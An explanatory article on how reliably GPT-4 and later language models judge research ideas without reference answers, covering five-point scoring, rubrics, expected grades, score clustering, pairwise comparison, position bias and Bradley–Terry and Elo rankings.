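# Reliability of GPT-4 as a judge of research ideas: five-point scoring and pairwise comparison without a reference answer

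## Why research ideas are graded without a correct answer, and how GPT-4 came to do it

A research idea is a proposal for a study, written before any results exist. It names a problem, a method for attacking it, and an experiment that would show whether the method works. Since 2023, researchers have built many programs that write such proposals with large language models (LLMs), and they need to know whether each new program's proposals are better than the last one's. Asking human experts is slow and expensive, so many studies of these programs use an LLM judge, which is a model prompted to grade or compare texts in place of a human evaluator. In the early studies the judge was often GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It either gave a single idea a whole-number grade, usually from 1 to 5, or picked the better of two ideas.

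An invented example, which we can call the rewording idea, addresses the problem that chatbots sometimes give false answers in a confident tone. The method is to ask the chatbot the same question in five different wordings and flag the answer as doubtful if the replies disagree. The experiment is to ask it 1,000 trivia questions with known answers and count how many wrong answers the flag catches, compared with asking the chatbot how sure it is.

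The idea is easy to try, but a reader who follows the field will suspect that somebody has already published something close to it. It is hard to say in advance whether the flag would catch many errors, because a chatbot that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in all five wordings. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), separates these questions into novelty (how the idea differs from existing work), feasibility (whether anyone could carry out its steps) and value (how much the contribution would matter). A judge has to assess all three before the experiment has produced any results, and without an answer key.

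Reference-free evaluation means grading a text without a correct or model answer to compare it with. The judge may still have other material to read. *InsightPro* (2026), for instance, gives two model judges the same set of related papers alongside each proposal and has them grade the proposal's contribution from 1 to 5 against the closest prior work. The evaluation is still reference-free because none of those papers shows what the right proposal would have been.

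### What overlap with a published paper measures

The obvious alternative is to treat a published paper as the answer key. In *SciMON*, Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) built a dataset this way from 67,408 papers on language processing. Their software separated the sentences in each abstract that describe the background from those that describe the paper's own contribution. A model then read the background and proposed an idea, with the paper's own idea sentence as the target. According to *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), the automatic scores came from surface similarity measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share.

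Many good ideas can follow from the same literature, but scoring an idea by how closely it matches the published paper rewards reconstructing that paper. Suppose the published paper on overconfident chatbots had proposed a detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity. The rewording idea shares almost no words with that proposal and would get a very low score, whatever its merits. A light paraphrase of the paper's abstract would score near the top while proposing nothing new.

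In *Research Agent*, Baek, Jauhar and colleagues (2024) gave roughly this reason for not using reference answers: each starting paper may lead to many valid ideas, and listing them all would take experts a great deal of time. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) had a further reason in *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*. Their system picked its own background material from a collection of web pages, so it rarely started from the same place as the published hypothesis, and comparing the two results would have meant little. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) contains an example of what overlap scoring misses. Given a paper about contradictions between peer reviewers, GPT-4 suggested studying how such contradictions affect the outcome of the review. The evaluators considered this a strong and novel problem, but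 a word-overlap score would have counted it as a miss because the paper had not mentioned it.

Reference matching is useful for testing whether a program can reach the same idea as human researchers. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) gives a system the papers that inspired a target paper, then scores how closely the system's idea resembles the target. This test works only if the program did not read the target paper during training, so Wang and colleagues tested on papers from 2022 with models whose training data ended earlier. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers evaluate idea generation by whether an idea recovers a published one, stays on topic or seems novel to an expert, and that each of these compares the idea with something different. A high match score is not evidence that the idea was the best one available.

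### From chatbot answers to research ideas

People who evaluated chatbots had faced the same difficulty. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no correct answer, and word overlap with a sample post is a poor measure of quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using strong language models to judge the responses and tested whether this worked.

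The MT-Bench test has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics. Six chatbots of very different quality answered them. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared pairs of answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The people cast about 3,000 votes. Agreement in this study is the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

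On first-part answers, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%, where chance would give 50%. This result made LLM judges respectable, but the 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. In the rest, at least one side chose a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the researchers counted as a tie. With those votes included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where chance would give 33%. GPT-4 still agrees with humans about as often as a second human does.

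Researchers began applying the method to research ideas within months. In May 2023 Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write ideas, which human experts found short on technical depth and novelty. By September Yang and colleagues were using it to grade machine-written hypotheses in social science on a five-point scale for validity, novelty and helpfulness. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had, but it isn't obvious that a language model can. In November *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (2023) added a prompt that told ChatGPT to act as an expert in biomedicine and score a hypothesis from 0 to 3. Baek and colleagues then used GPT-4 for both five-point scoring and pairwise comparison.

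The judge models have since changed, but the rationale is the same. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) averages ten-point scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, citing the lack of ground-truth references for idea generation.

### Why the chatbot result need not carry over

The human voters in MT-Bench read two answers to a fairly ordinary question and said which they preferred. A graduate student can do this competently on the spot. To grade the rewording idea, however, a judge has to know what others have published on chatbot errors and guess how an experiment would turn out.

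In the same study, Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 judged answers to mathematics questions. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately, and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but the result is a concern for grading research ideas, which have no reference answer.

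GPT-4's agreement with humans also depended on the quality gap between the chatbots, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation, to GPT-4 itself. Studies of idea generation often compare variants of a single system, with one component switched on or off. Those variants are probably closely matched, and GPT-4 agreed with people least on such pairs, even when judging chat.

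A chatbot's makers want people to like its answers, so human preference is close to what they care about, but a researcher who likes a proposal may be wrong about it. MT-Bench also asked for one overall verdict combining accuracy, relevance and creativity, whereas a research idea can be highly novel and still unworkable.

GPT-4 may still be a good judge of ideas, but the 85% figure is evidence about chat, so ideas need their own tests. In an early test by Yang and colleagues, three doctoral students in marketing graded 400 hypotheses by the same written standards that GPT-4 received. On novelty, GPT-4 and the experts gave exactly the same grade 39% of the time, while the experts matched one another 34% of the time. The researchers called the consistency surprisingly high and noted that the average gap was under one point. The comparison with the experts' own agreement is encouraging, but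 the small gap is less so, because on a five-point scale a judge that gave every hypothesis a 3 could never be more than two points off.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Researchers who call an LLM judge reliable may mean any of three properties, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The least demanding form of reliability is repeatability. A judge should give the rewording idea the same verdict today and tomorrow, and whether the idea appears first or second in a pair. Yang and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero for this reason. Repeatability is easy to test because it takes no experts, but it proves little by itself, since a judge that gave every idea a 4 would pass perfectly. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that their attempts to make GPT-4's choices more consistent may not make them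 more accurate.

Most published claims concern agreement with experts, meaning how closely the judge's grades or choices match those of human researchers in the field. This agreement depends on who the experts are, how much they agree with each other, and which quality they are grading. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that a check on an evaluator holds only for the property it covered. For example, showing that a model matches experts on clarity does not test its novelty grades.

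A laboratory deciding where to spend six months instead needs a judge that predicts which ideas will work. For the rewording idea, checking that prediction means running the 1,000 questions and seeing whether the flag beats the chatbot's own stated confidence. This property takes the most work to test because the only way to test it is to carry the ideas out.

These properties are only partly linked. A judge whose grades change from run to run cannot agree closely with anyone, so poor repeatability limits expert agreement. Low expert agreement does not limit prediction in the same way, because experts misjudge proposals too. A model could match experts closely by sharing their mistakes, or it could, at least in principle, disagree with them and be right.

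### Which GPT-4, and whether anyone can still run it

Even the simplest of these checks, running the judge again, is possible only while the same model is available. "GPT-4" is the name of a family of models, so two studies that both report a "GPT-4 judge" may have used different ones. GPT-4 Turbo followed the original GPT-4 in November 2023, and GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model, came in May 2024. OpenAI issues each model as one or more snapshots, which are fixed versions with a date in the name, and sells access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the models.

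The table combines release dates from OpenAI's *Changelog* with shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. For the two oldest snapshots, the release months come from their names.

| Model | Snapshot | Released | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
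| GPT-4 Turbo, preview | gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, only the last two GPT-4o snapshots in the table still accept requests, and they are due to shut down on 14 January, according to OpenAI's newest list. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the October shutdown went ahead. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement listed gpt-4-1106-preview again with the October date, but a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the model had already been shut down in March.

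That snapshot matters more than most because Baek and colleagues used it, the GPT-4 release of 6 November 2023, and nobody can now repeat their evaluation exactly through the standard API. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but someone checking an academic paper seems unlikely to do so. Developers ordinarily switch to the replacement OpenAI recommends, which Batista warns may not behave identically. This is a problem for five-point grades because Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. An average of 4.2 from the November 2023 snapshot is therefore a different measurement from an average of 4.2 from a 2026 model. Anyone checking the older studies has to work from the ideas, prompts and grades that the researchers saved.

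## Scoring one idea at a time on a five-point scale

In Likert scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge grades a single idea on a stated criterion without seeing the competing ideas. Grading 100 ideas on one criterion takes 100 calls to the model, while comparing every idea with every other takes 4,950. However, Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss small differences between answers.

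Anyone setting up such an evaluation has to make choices, most of which can change the grades. ResearchAgent, an idea-writing program whose output Baek and colleagues graded with GPT-4, is a good example to follow because its makers published their prompts and rubrics.

### Criteria, rubric and context

Baek and colleagues divided each idea into a problem, a method and an experiment, and picked five criteria for each part. For the problem, these were clarity, relevance, originality, feasibility and significance. A complete idea gets 15 grades, so a reader can distinguish qualities that a single overall grade would combine. The prompt asks for one grade at a time.

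Asking for all the grades in one call would be cheaper, but it risks a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and measured how much the sub-scores correlated beyond what the essays' real quality explained. Among six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median of this excess correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Fluent writing in a research proposal could plausibly raise its feasibility grade in the same way.

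Scoring each criterion in a separate call helps only if each prompt is specific to its criterion. Baek and colleagues' published template for judging problems has a slot for the criterion's name, followed by a fixed instruction to focus on how clearly the problem is defined. If GPT-4 received that wording for all five criteria, its originality grades may partly reflect clarity. But the researchers may have used different wording for each criterion and published only the clarity version.

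The rubric has to define the scores. In ResearchAgent's rubric for originality, a problem earns a 2 for slight variations on known studies, a 3 for some new angles that are not distinct enough from existing work, and a 5 for a challenge that nobody has explored before. The rewording idea would probably get a 2 or a 3. Without such descriptions, a 3 could mean an average published paper or a barely acceptable proposal, and the judge has to pick one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and a Llama model, found that good agreement with humans required both a description of each grade and a reference answer. Research ideas have no reference answer, so scoring them relies more on the descriptions.

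Detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers were correct. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but prompt design rarely affected their accuracy.

Grades from 1 to 5 are a reasonable default for research ideas, but the choice is mostly convention. The evidence for it is moderate, and nobody has shown that it is the best choice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale (0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement) and worst on the 0–10 scale (0.805). But on the open-ended chat questions of MT-Bench,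 the 0–10 scale did best, and agreement was much weaker on every scale, at 0.57 or below. The study also allowed fractional scores, which the usual format does not. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the best range varied by judge and dataset.

GPT-4 received the titles and abstracts of the paper the idea started from and of related papers. When grading a method, it also saw the problem the method was meant to solve, and when grading an experiment, it saw both the problem and the method. The papers were the same ones the program had used to write the idea, so if someone had published the rewording idea elsewhere, GPT-4 could not have learned of it from the prompt.

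### Reasons, temperature and repeated calls

ResearchAgent prompts the judge to write a review, then feedback, then the grade. Because a language model bases each word on the text before it, the reasons can influence the grade only if they come before it. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, asking GPT-4 to reason first cut the number of wrong answers it accepted from 14 to 6. The benefit is probably smaller for a criterion like originality with a full rubric, since *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that reasoning added less once the prompt contained detailed criteria. Written reasons still let a person check the basis for a grade, for instance whether the judge can name an earlier paper that makes the idea unoriginal.

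At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most probable grade nearly every time. At higher temperatures, the same idea can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) drew ten grades for each chatbot reply from 12 openly available judge models at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

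This scatter affects averages less than single grades. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small test in which a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores grew from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, yet the average scores ranked the items equally well at all three. The items were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels. Research ideas from two versions of the same program would be harder to rank.

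Grades are easier to reproduce at a temperature of zero, but repeated grades at a higher temperature show how uncertain the judge is, and their average preserves some of that information. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaging several sampled scores worked better than taking a single score at temperature zero. Averaging also makes the result much steadier. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 spaceflight strategies five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the five-run average, where 1 would mean that repeating the grading did not change the result.

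A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough for a judge to reproduce its own essay scores well, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical gap between two trained human raters. Averaging more calls reduces a judge's random error but not its bias.

### Using the probabilities behind the grade

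Before a model prints a grade, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A token is the unit of text that a model produces in one step, and a grade such as "4" is usually one token. Printing the grade discards all the other probabilities. G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) described in *G-EVAL*, keeps them by multiplying each grade by its probability and adding up the results:

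expected grade = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two ideas, with nothing on grades 1 and 2:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Idea B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

For idea A, the sum is 0.3 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 4.1. At a temperature of zero, both ideas would get a 4, and the judge's slight preference for idea A would disappear.

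GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they had it grade each text 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of each grade as an estimate of its probability. If ideas A and B were each graded once at that temperature, A would score higher 39% of the time, B would score higher 14% of the time, and they would otherwise tie. If each idea's score were the average of 20 grades, A would score higher about 95% of the time.

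On news summaries, the weighting raised GPT-4's rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained more, from 0.346 to 0.401. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found a clearer benefit in predicting which of two chat replies people preferred. GPT-4o graded each reply separately from 1 to 9. Choosing the reply with the higher most-probable grade scored 84.0% on about 3,000 pairs, with half a point for a tie, and using expected grades raised this to 88.0%. The most probable grades had tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected grade picked the right reply 72% of the time. That accounts for nearly all of the gain, so the discarded probabilities contained information about quality.

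Asking for reasons before the grade leaves less of this information to recover. In the same study, the spread of GPT-4o's grade probabilities shrank by more than half after it wrote an explanation, because the explanation had already settled the verdict. When the researchers used expected grades, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.0% without reasons to 87.4% with them. A small Llama model's accuracy fell more, from 79.3% to 72.7%. A strong judge can therefore give written reasons with little loss of accuracy.

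Girrbach and colleagues compared expected grades with two other scores taken from inside the model. For the first, they asked the model whether a reply was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The second came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B, the better of two replies got the higher expected grade 80% of the time, against 76% for printed grades on a ten-point scale. But expected grades did no better at matching ratings of single replies, where the average correlation was 0.60, against 0.61 for printed grades. The probability of "yes" matched those ratings less well (0.53) because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

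Expected grades can also reduce accuracy. With Qwen3 14B, they lowered accuracy on pairs from 74% to 64%, while a probe on the same model reached 78%, which suggests that the model represented quality better than its output probabilities showed. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, did not follow the new prompts at all. Probes need training examples and access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-4. One low-effort method in the study used replies from strong models as good examples and replies from weak models as bad ones. For research ideas, a probe trained this way might learn to recognise which model wrote a proposal.

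### Score clustering

Expected grades are useful largely because judges give nearly all ideas the same few grades, usually above the middle of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this score clustering to grading each response without another to compare it with, since most responses seem strong in isolation. Some of their judges gave average grades of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that had lost a comparison.

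Grades can also cluster near the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues saw grades pile up on a single number such as 3, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. This compression also appears in newer models. In the essay-grading tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges' grades rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each extra point in the human grade. Noise in the human grades also lowers that figure, but a judge as noisy as one human rater would still have shown a rise of more than 0.50. But when Sunkavalli used a check that allows for such noise, the compression remained on two of four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. It is worth plotting the grades from one's own judge before assuming they follow any particular pattern.

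Clustered grades produce many ties. Suppose a judge grades 100 ideas and gives 80 of them a 4, 15 a 5 and five a 3. About two thirds of all possible pairs are then tied, and a laboratory that wants the best ten must choose among 15 ideas with the same grade. When Girrbach and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on pairs of replies, using a five-point scale, it gave the better reply a higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal grade in 92.6%, so it tied on about 42%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. Most of the newly separated pairs were in the right order, but the share of pairs in which the worse reply got the higher grade also rose, from 7% to 12%.

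Clustering also produces high averages that mean little. ResearchAgent averaged 4.52 from GPT-4 on the problem part of its ideas, and a stripped-down version that read only one paper averaged 4.20. If the judge gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5, a 4.20 shows little except that the idea came from a competent writer. The difference of 0.32 is more informative than either average because both came from the same judge and rubric.

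Averages from different judges are harder still to compare. In this invented example, the judges put four ideas in exactly the same order:

| Idea | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording idea | 3 | 2 |
| Second idea | 4 | 3 |
| Third idea | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth idea | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 |

These judges would be identical on any rank-based measure of agreement, though one is a full point harsher. Sunkavalli found a gap nearly this large among real judges. All 12 models correlated about equally well with the human scores on 977 Portuguese essays (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, equivalent to about 0.9 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, or roughly half a point on the 1-to-5 scale. A research group that upgraded its judge halfway through a project could easily mistake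 such a shift for a decline in the quality of its ideas.

### A rubric written from ten graded examples

Baek and colleagues tried to bring GPT-4's grades closer to those of human researchers. For each criterion, they collected ten ideas that researchers with at least three published papers had graded from 1 to 5. They showed these examples to GPT-4 and had it write a description of each grade. Five human evaluators then reviewed the descriptions; two agreed with them strongly and three moderately.

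This method is attractive because it needs very few human grades. But ten examples for five grades is about two per grade, and the examples came mainly from computer science. GPT-4 probably filled in much of the rubric from its general knowledge of what reviewers write.

Without the induced rubric, GPT-4's grades had a skewed distribution that looked unlike the humans'. With the rubric, the distribution moved closer to theirs. This is an improvement if the judge is using more of the scale, but it does not show that the right ideas got the right grades. Suppose experts give four ideas the grades 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge gives the same ideas 2, 3, 4 and 5. The distributions are identical, but the judge's ranking is reversed. The prompt also includes a warning against "a tendency towards uniformly high ratings (4-5) unless fully justified", which can push grades down without identifying the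 ideas that deserve it. Testing whether GPT-4 grades the right ideas highly requires comparing the grades idea by idea, which Baek and colleagues did separately.

Before the final grading, ResearchAgent revised its ideas using feedback from reviewing programs that applied the same criteria as the final grading. Average grades rose, then levelled off after three rounds. Some of that rise may come from ideas fitting the rubric's wording better, without any improvement that an independent expert would notice. When the researchers graded ideas without any revision, the full program still beat its stripped-down versions. The revisions therefore don't explain its lead, though they may have inflated the grades.

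### Whether the grades may be averaged

Averaging grades or computing an expected grade treats the steps between grades as equal, so moving from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. A rubric guarantees only the order of the grades. In ResearchAgent's originality rubric, a 2 is a problem with slight variations from existing studies, a 3 offers some new angles, a 4 is well differentiated from existing studies, and a 5 sets a new direction for research. The step from 4 to 5 looks bigger than the step from 2 to 3.

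The spacing between points on the scale can decide which program ranks higher. Suppose one program's three ideas get 4, 4 and 4, and another's get 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4.0. A laboratory looking for a breakthrough might count a 5 as a 7, which would raise the second program's average to 5.3. A laboratory that has to carry out every idea might count a 2 as a 0, which would lower the second program's average to 3.3.

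Comparing the shares of two programs' ideas that reached at least a 2, 3, 4 and 5 can show whether the spacing between grades matters. If one program's share is never lower than the other's and is sometimes higher, it has the higher average under any spacing that keeps the grades in order. Idea A likewise has a higher expected grade than idea B under any such spacing, since A has a 90% chance of at least a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5, compared with 70% and 10% for B.

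Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested a comparison that uses only the order of the grades. It takes the chance that one reply gets a higher grade than the other and subtracts the chance that it gets a lower one, which is 39% minus 14% for ideas A and B. With GPT-4o, this scored 87.8% on the chat pairs, almost the same as the 88.0% for expected grades. Medians, which also need no assumption about spacing, scored only 84.6% because they often tied. Treating the grades as evenly spaced therefore did no harm when picking the better of two replies. Treating the gap between 4.20 and 4.52 as an amount of quality is harder to justify, and a study that gives such averages should also report how many ideas received each grade.

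## Comparing two ideas and turning the choices into a ranking

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two ideas together and picks the better one on a given criterion. The judge does not have to decide what a score of 4 means, and researchers do not have to assume that scores are evenly spaced. But each verdict records only which idea won, so turning many verdicts into a ranking requires a further calculation. The judge may also favor an idea because of its position in the prompt.

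### Setting up the comparison

Both ideas should address the same topic. If a judge compares the rewording idea with a proposal on machine translation, its choice may only reflect a preference for one topic. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four idea-writing programs, including ResearchAgent, on 100 topics in language processing. Each program wrote one proposal per topic, and two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared every pair of proposals within a topic. This gave six pairs per topic, or 600 in total.

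The judge should not know who wrote each idea. Deleting the names may not be enough, because writing style can reveal the author. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked experts to review ideas from human researchers and from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the review, a model rewrote every proposal in the same style and format. In a small check, experts could then tell the human ideas from the machine ones 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One of the researchers also read every rewritten human proposal to make sure its content was preserved.

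As with grades, it helps to ask for a separate verdict on each criterion, because a single overall verdict can hide trade-offs. Ma and colleagues asked for a winner or a tie on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, with a short reason each time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and ties counted as half a win, their program, InsightAgents, had a win rate of 89% on novelty but only 26% on feasibility against its closest rival, AI Scientist-v2.

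Whether to allow ties is less clear. Without them, the judge has to pick a winner even between ideas it would rate equally. But in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on chatbot replies depended more on the order of the replies and contradicted one another more often when ties were allowed.

Judging each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, can produce ties even if the judge isn't asked to declare them, provided a changed verdict counts as a tie, as it did in MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues also suggested judging each pair once and assigning the positions at random, which takes half as many comparisons. Over many pairs this favours neither program, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

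### Position bias, and what swapping the order repairs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how large position bias could be. They had GPT-4 grade the replies of two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions, with both replies in one prompt. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its reply came first and 23.8% when it came second. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. When Vicuna was compared with the weaker Alpaca-13B, only four verdicts changed.

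The order in which GPT-4 sees two texts matters most when they are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking GPT-4 to compare the two replies in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs. It favoured whichever reply came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%.

But the direction of the bias varies. ChatGPT, which Wang and colleagues also tested as a judge, favoured the second reply. GPT-4 itself leaned towards the second side when judging debates in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024). In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The paper presents this gap as an important difference between the judges, but four questions in 29 could easily be chance.

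Anyone using a judge should therefore measure its position bias on their own ideas, since a correction that worked for another model or task may make the bias worse. When the judge's token probabilities are available, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, suggest moving the cut-off for a win. If the first text wins too often, the researcher raises the probability it needs to win above 50%, until each position wins half the time.

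Newer judges are more consistent on research ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave the same verdict whichever idea came first on only 45% of pairs. Ma and colleagues report 83–92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72–88% for Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the criterion. Both of these newer judges were least consistent on significance.

Swapping the order stops a program from gaining an advantage because its ideas appear first. It does much less to make the verdicts correct. Three of the researchers in the study by Wang and colleagues labelled the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT replies themselves and took their majority verdict as the truth:

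| GPT-4's procedure | Match with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Grades first, then reasons | 52.7% |
| Reasons first | 56.5% |
| Reasons first, six answers averaged | 60.9% |
| Reasons first, three answers in each order averaged | 62.5% |

The last two procedures use the same number of answers, so the 1.6-point difference between them, or about one pair in 80, comes from balancing the order. Most of the improvement came from asking for reasons first and from averaging. Individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time, but that figure is inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

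Unstable verdicts are still useful because they help identify pairs that a person should check. The same study replaced GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on the 20% of pairs where GPT-4's six answers were most mixed, and the match rose to 73.8%. GPT-4 had therefore been wrong on nine of those 16 pairs, compared with about six expected in a random 16.

Swapping the order of two ideas doesn't change a judge's preference if that preference doesn't depend on position. In the main test by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same clarity verdict in both orders on 91% of pairs. It gave InsightAgents a score of 77% on clarity against AI Scientist-v2, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave InsightAgents only 34% on the same proposals. At least one of these judges has a steady preference that has little to do with how clear the proposals are to a human reader. The steadier judge also did not always match experts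 better. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-Max kept its verdict after the swap on 92.5% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.2 on 71.3%, yet both matched the experts' overall preferences about 67% of the time.

### From verdicts to scores

The simplest score is the win rate, which is an idea's wins plus half its ties, divided by its number of comparisons. Suppose a judge compares the rewording idea with two other ideas for catching false answers from chatbots. The detector idea is to read the chatbot's internal activity, and the lookup idea is to check each answer against an encyclopedia. The judge compares each pair ten times, five in each order, and must pick a winner each time.

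| Idea | Wins against detector | Wins against rewording | Wins against lookup | Win rate | Strength | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | – | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 70% | 1.33 | 1,103 |
| Rewording | 4 of 10 | – | 7 of 10 | 55% | 0.89 | 1,026 |
| Lookup | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | 25% | 0 | 871 |

The strengths come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each idea i a single number s_i and turns the difference between two ideas into a probability:

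P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two ideas of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger idea a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that make the 30 observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the example sets the lookup idea's strength to 0. The detector idea leads the rewording idea by 0.44, which gives it a 61% chance of winning each of their comparisons, and it leads the lookup idea by 1.33, which gives it a 79% chance. Over 10 comparisons with each, its expected number of wins is 6.1 + 7.9 = 14, which is the number it won.

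When the judge compares every pair of ideas equally often, the win rate and the Bradley–Terry model give the same order. The orders can differ when some ideas are compared with weaker ones than others are. Suppose the judge compares a fourth idea only with the lookup idea and prefers the fourth idea seven times out of ten. Its win rate is 70%, as high as the detector idea's, but its Elo rating would be 1,019, well below the detector idea's 1,103, because it has beaten only the weakest of the other three.

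Elo ratings, which come from chess, are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. Multiplying a strength by about 174 converts it, and adding a constant puts the average at a round number, here 1,000. The chance of winning is then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap / 400))

where the gap is i's rating minus j's. For a gap of 100 points this is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives 91%. A 100-point lead can look decisive on a leaderboard, but the lower-rated program would still win more than a third of the comparisons.

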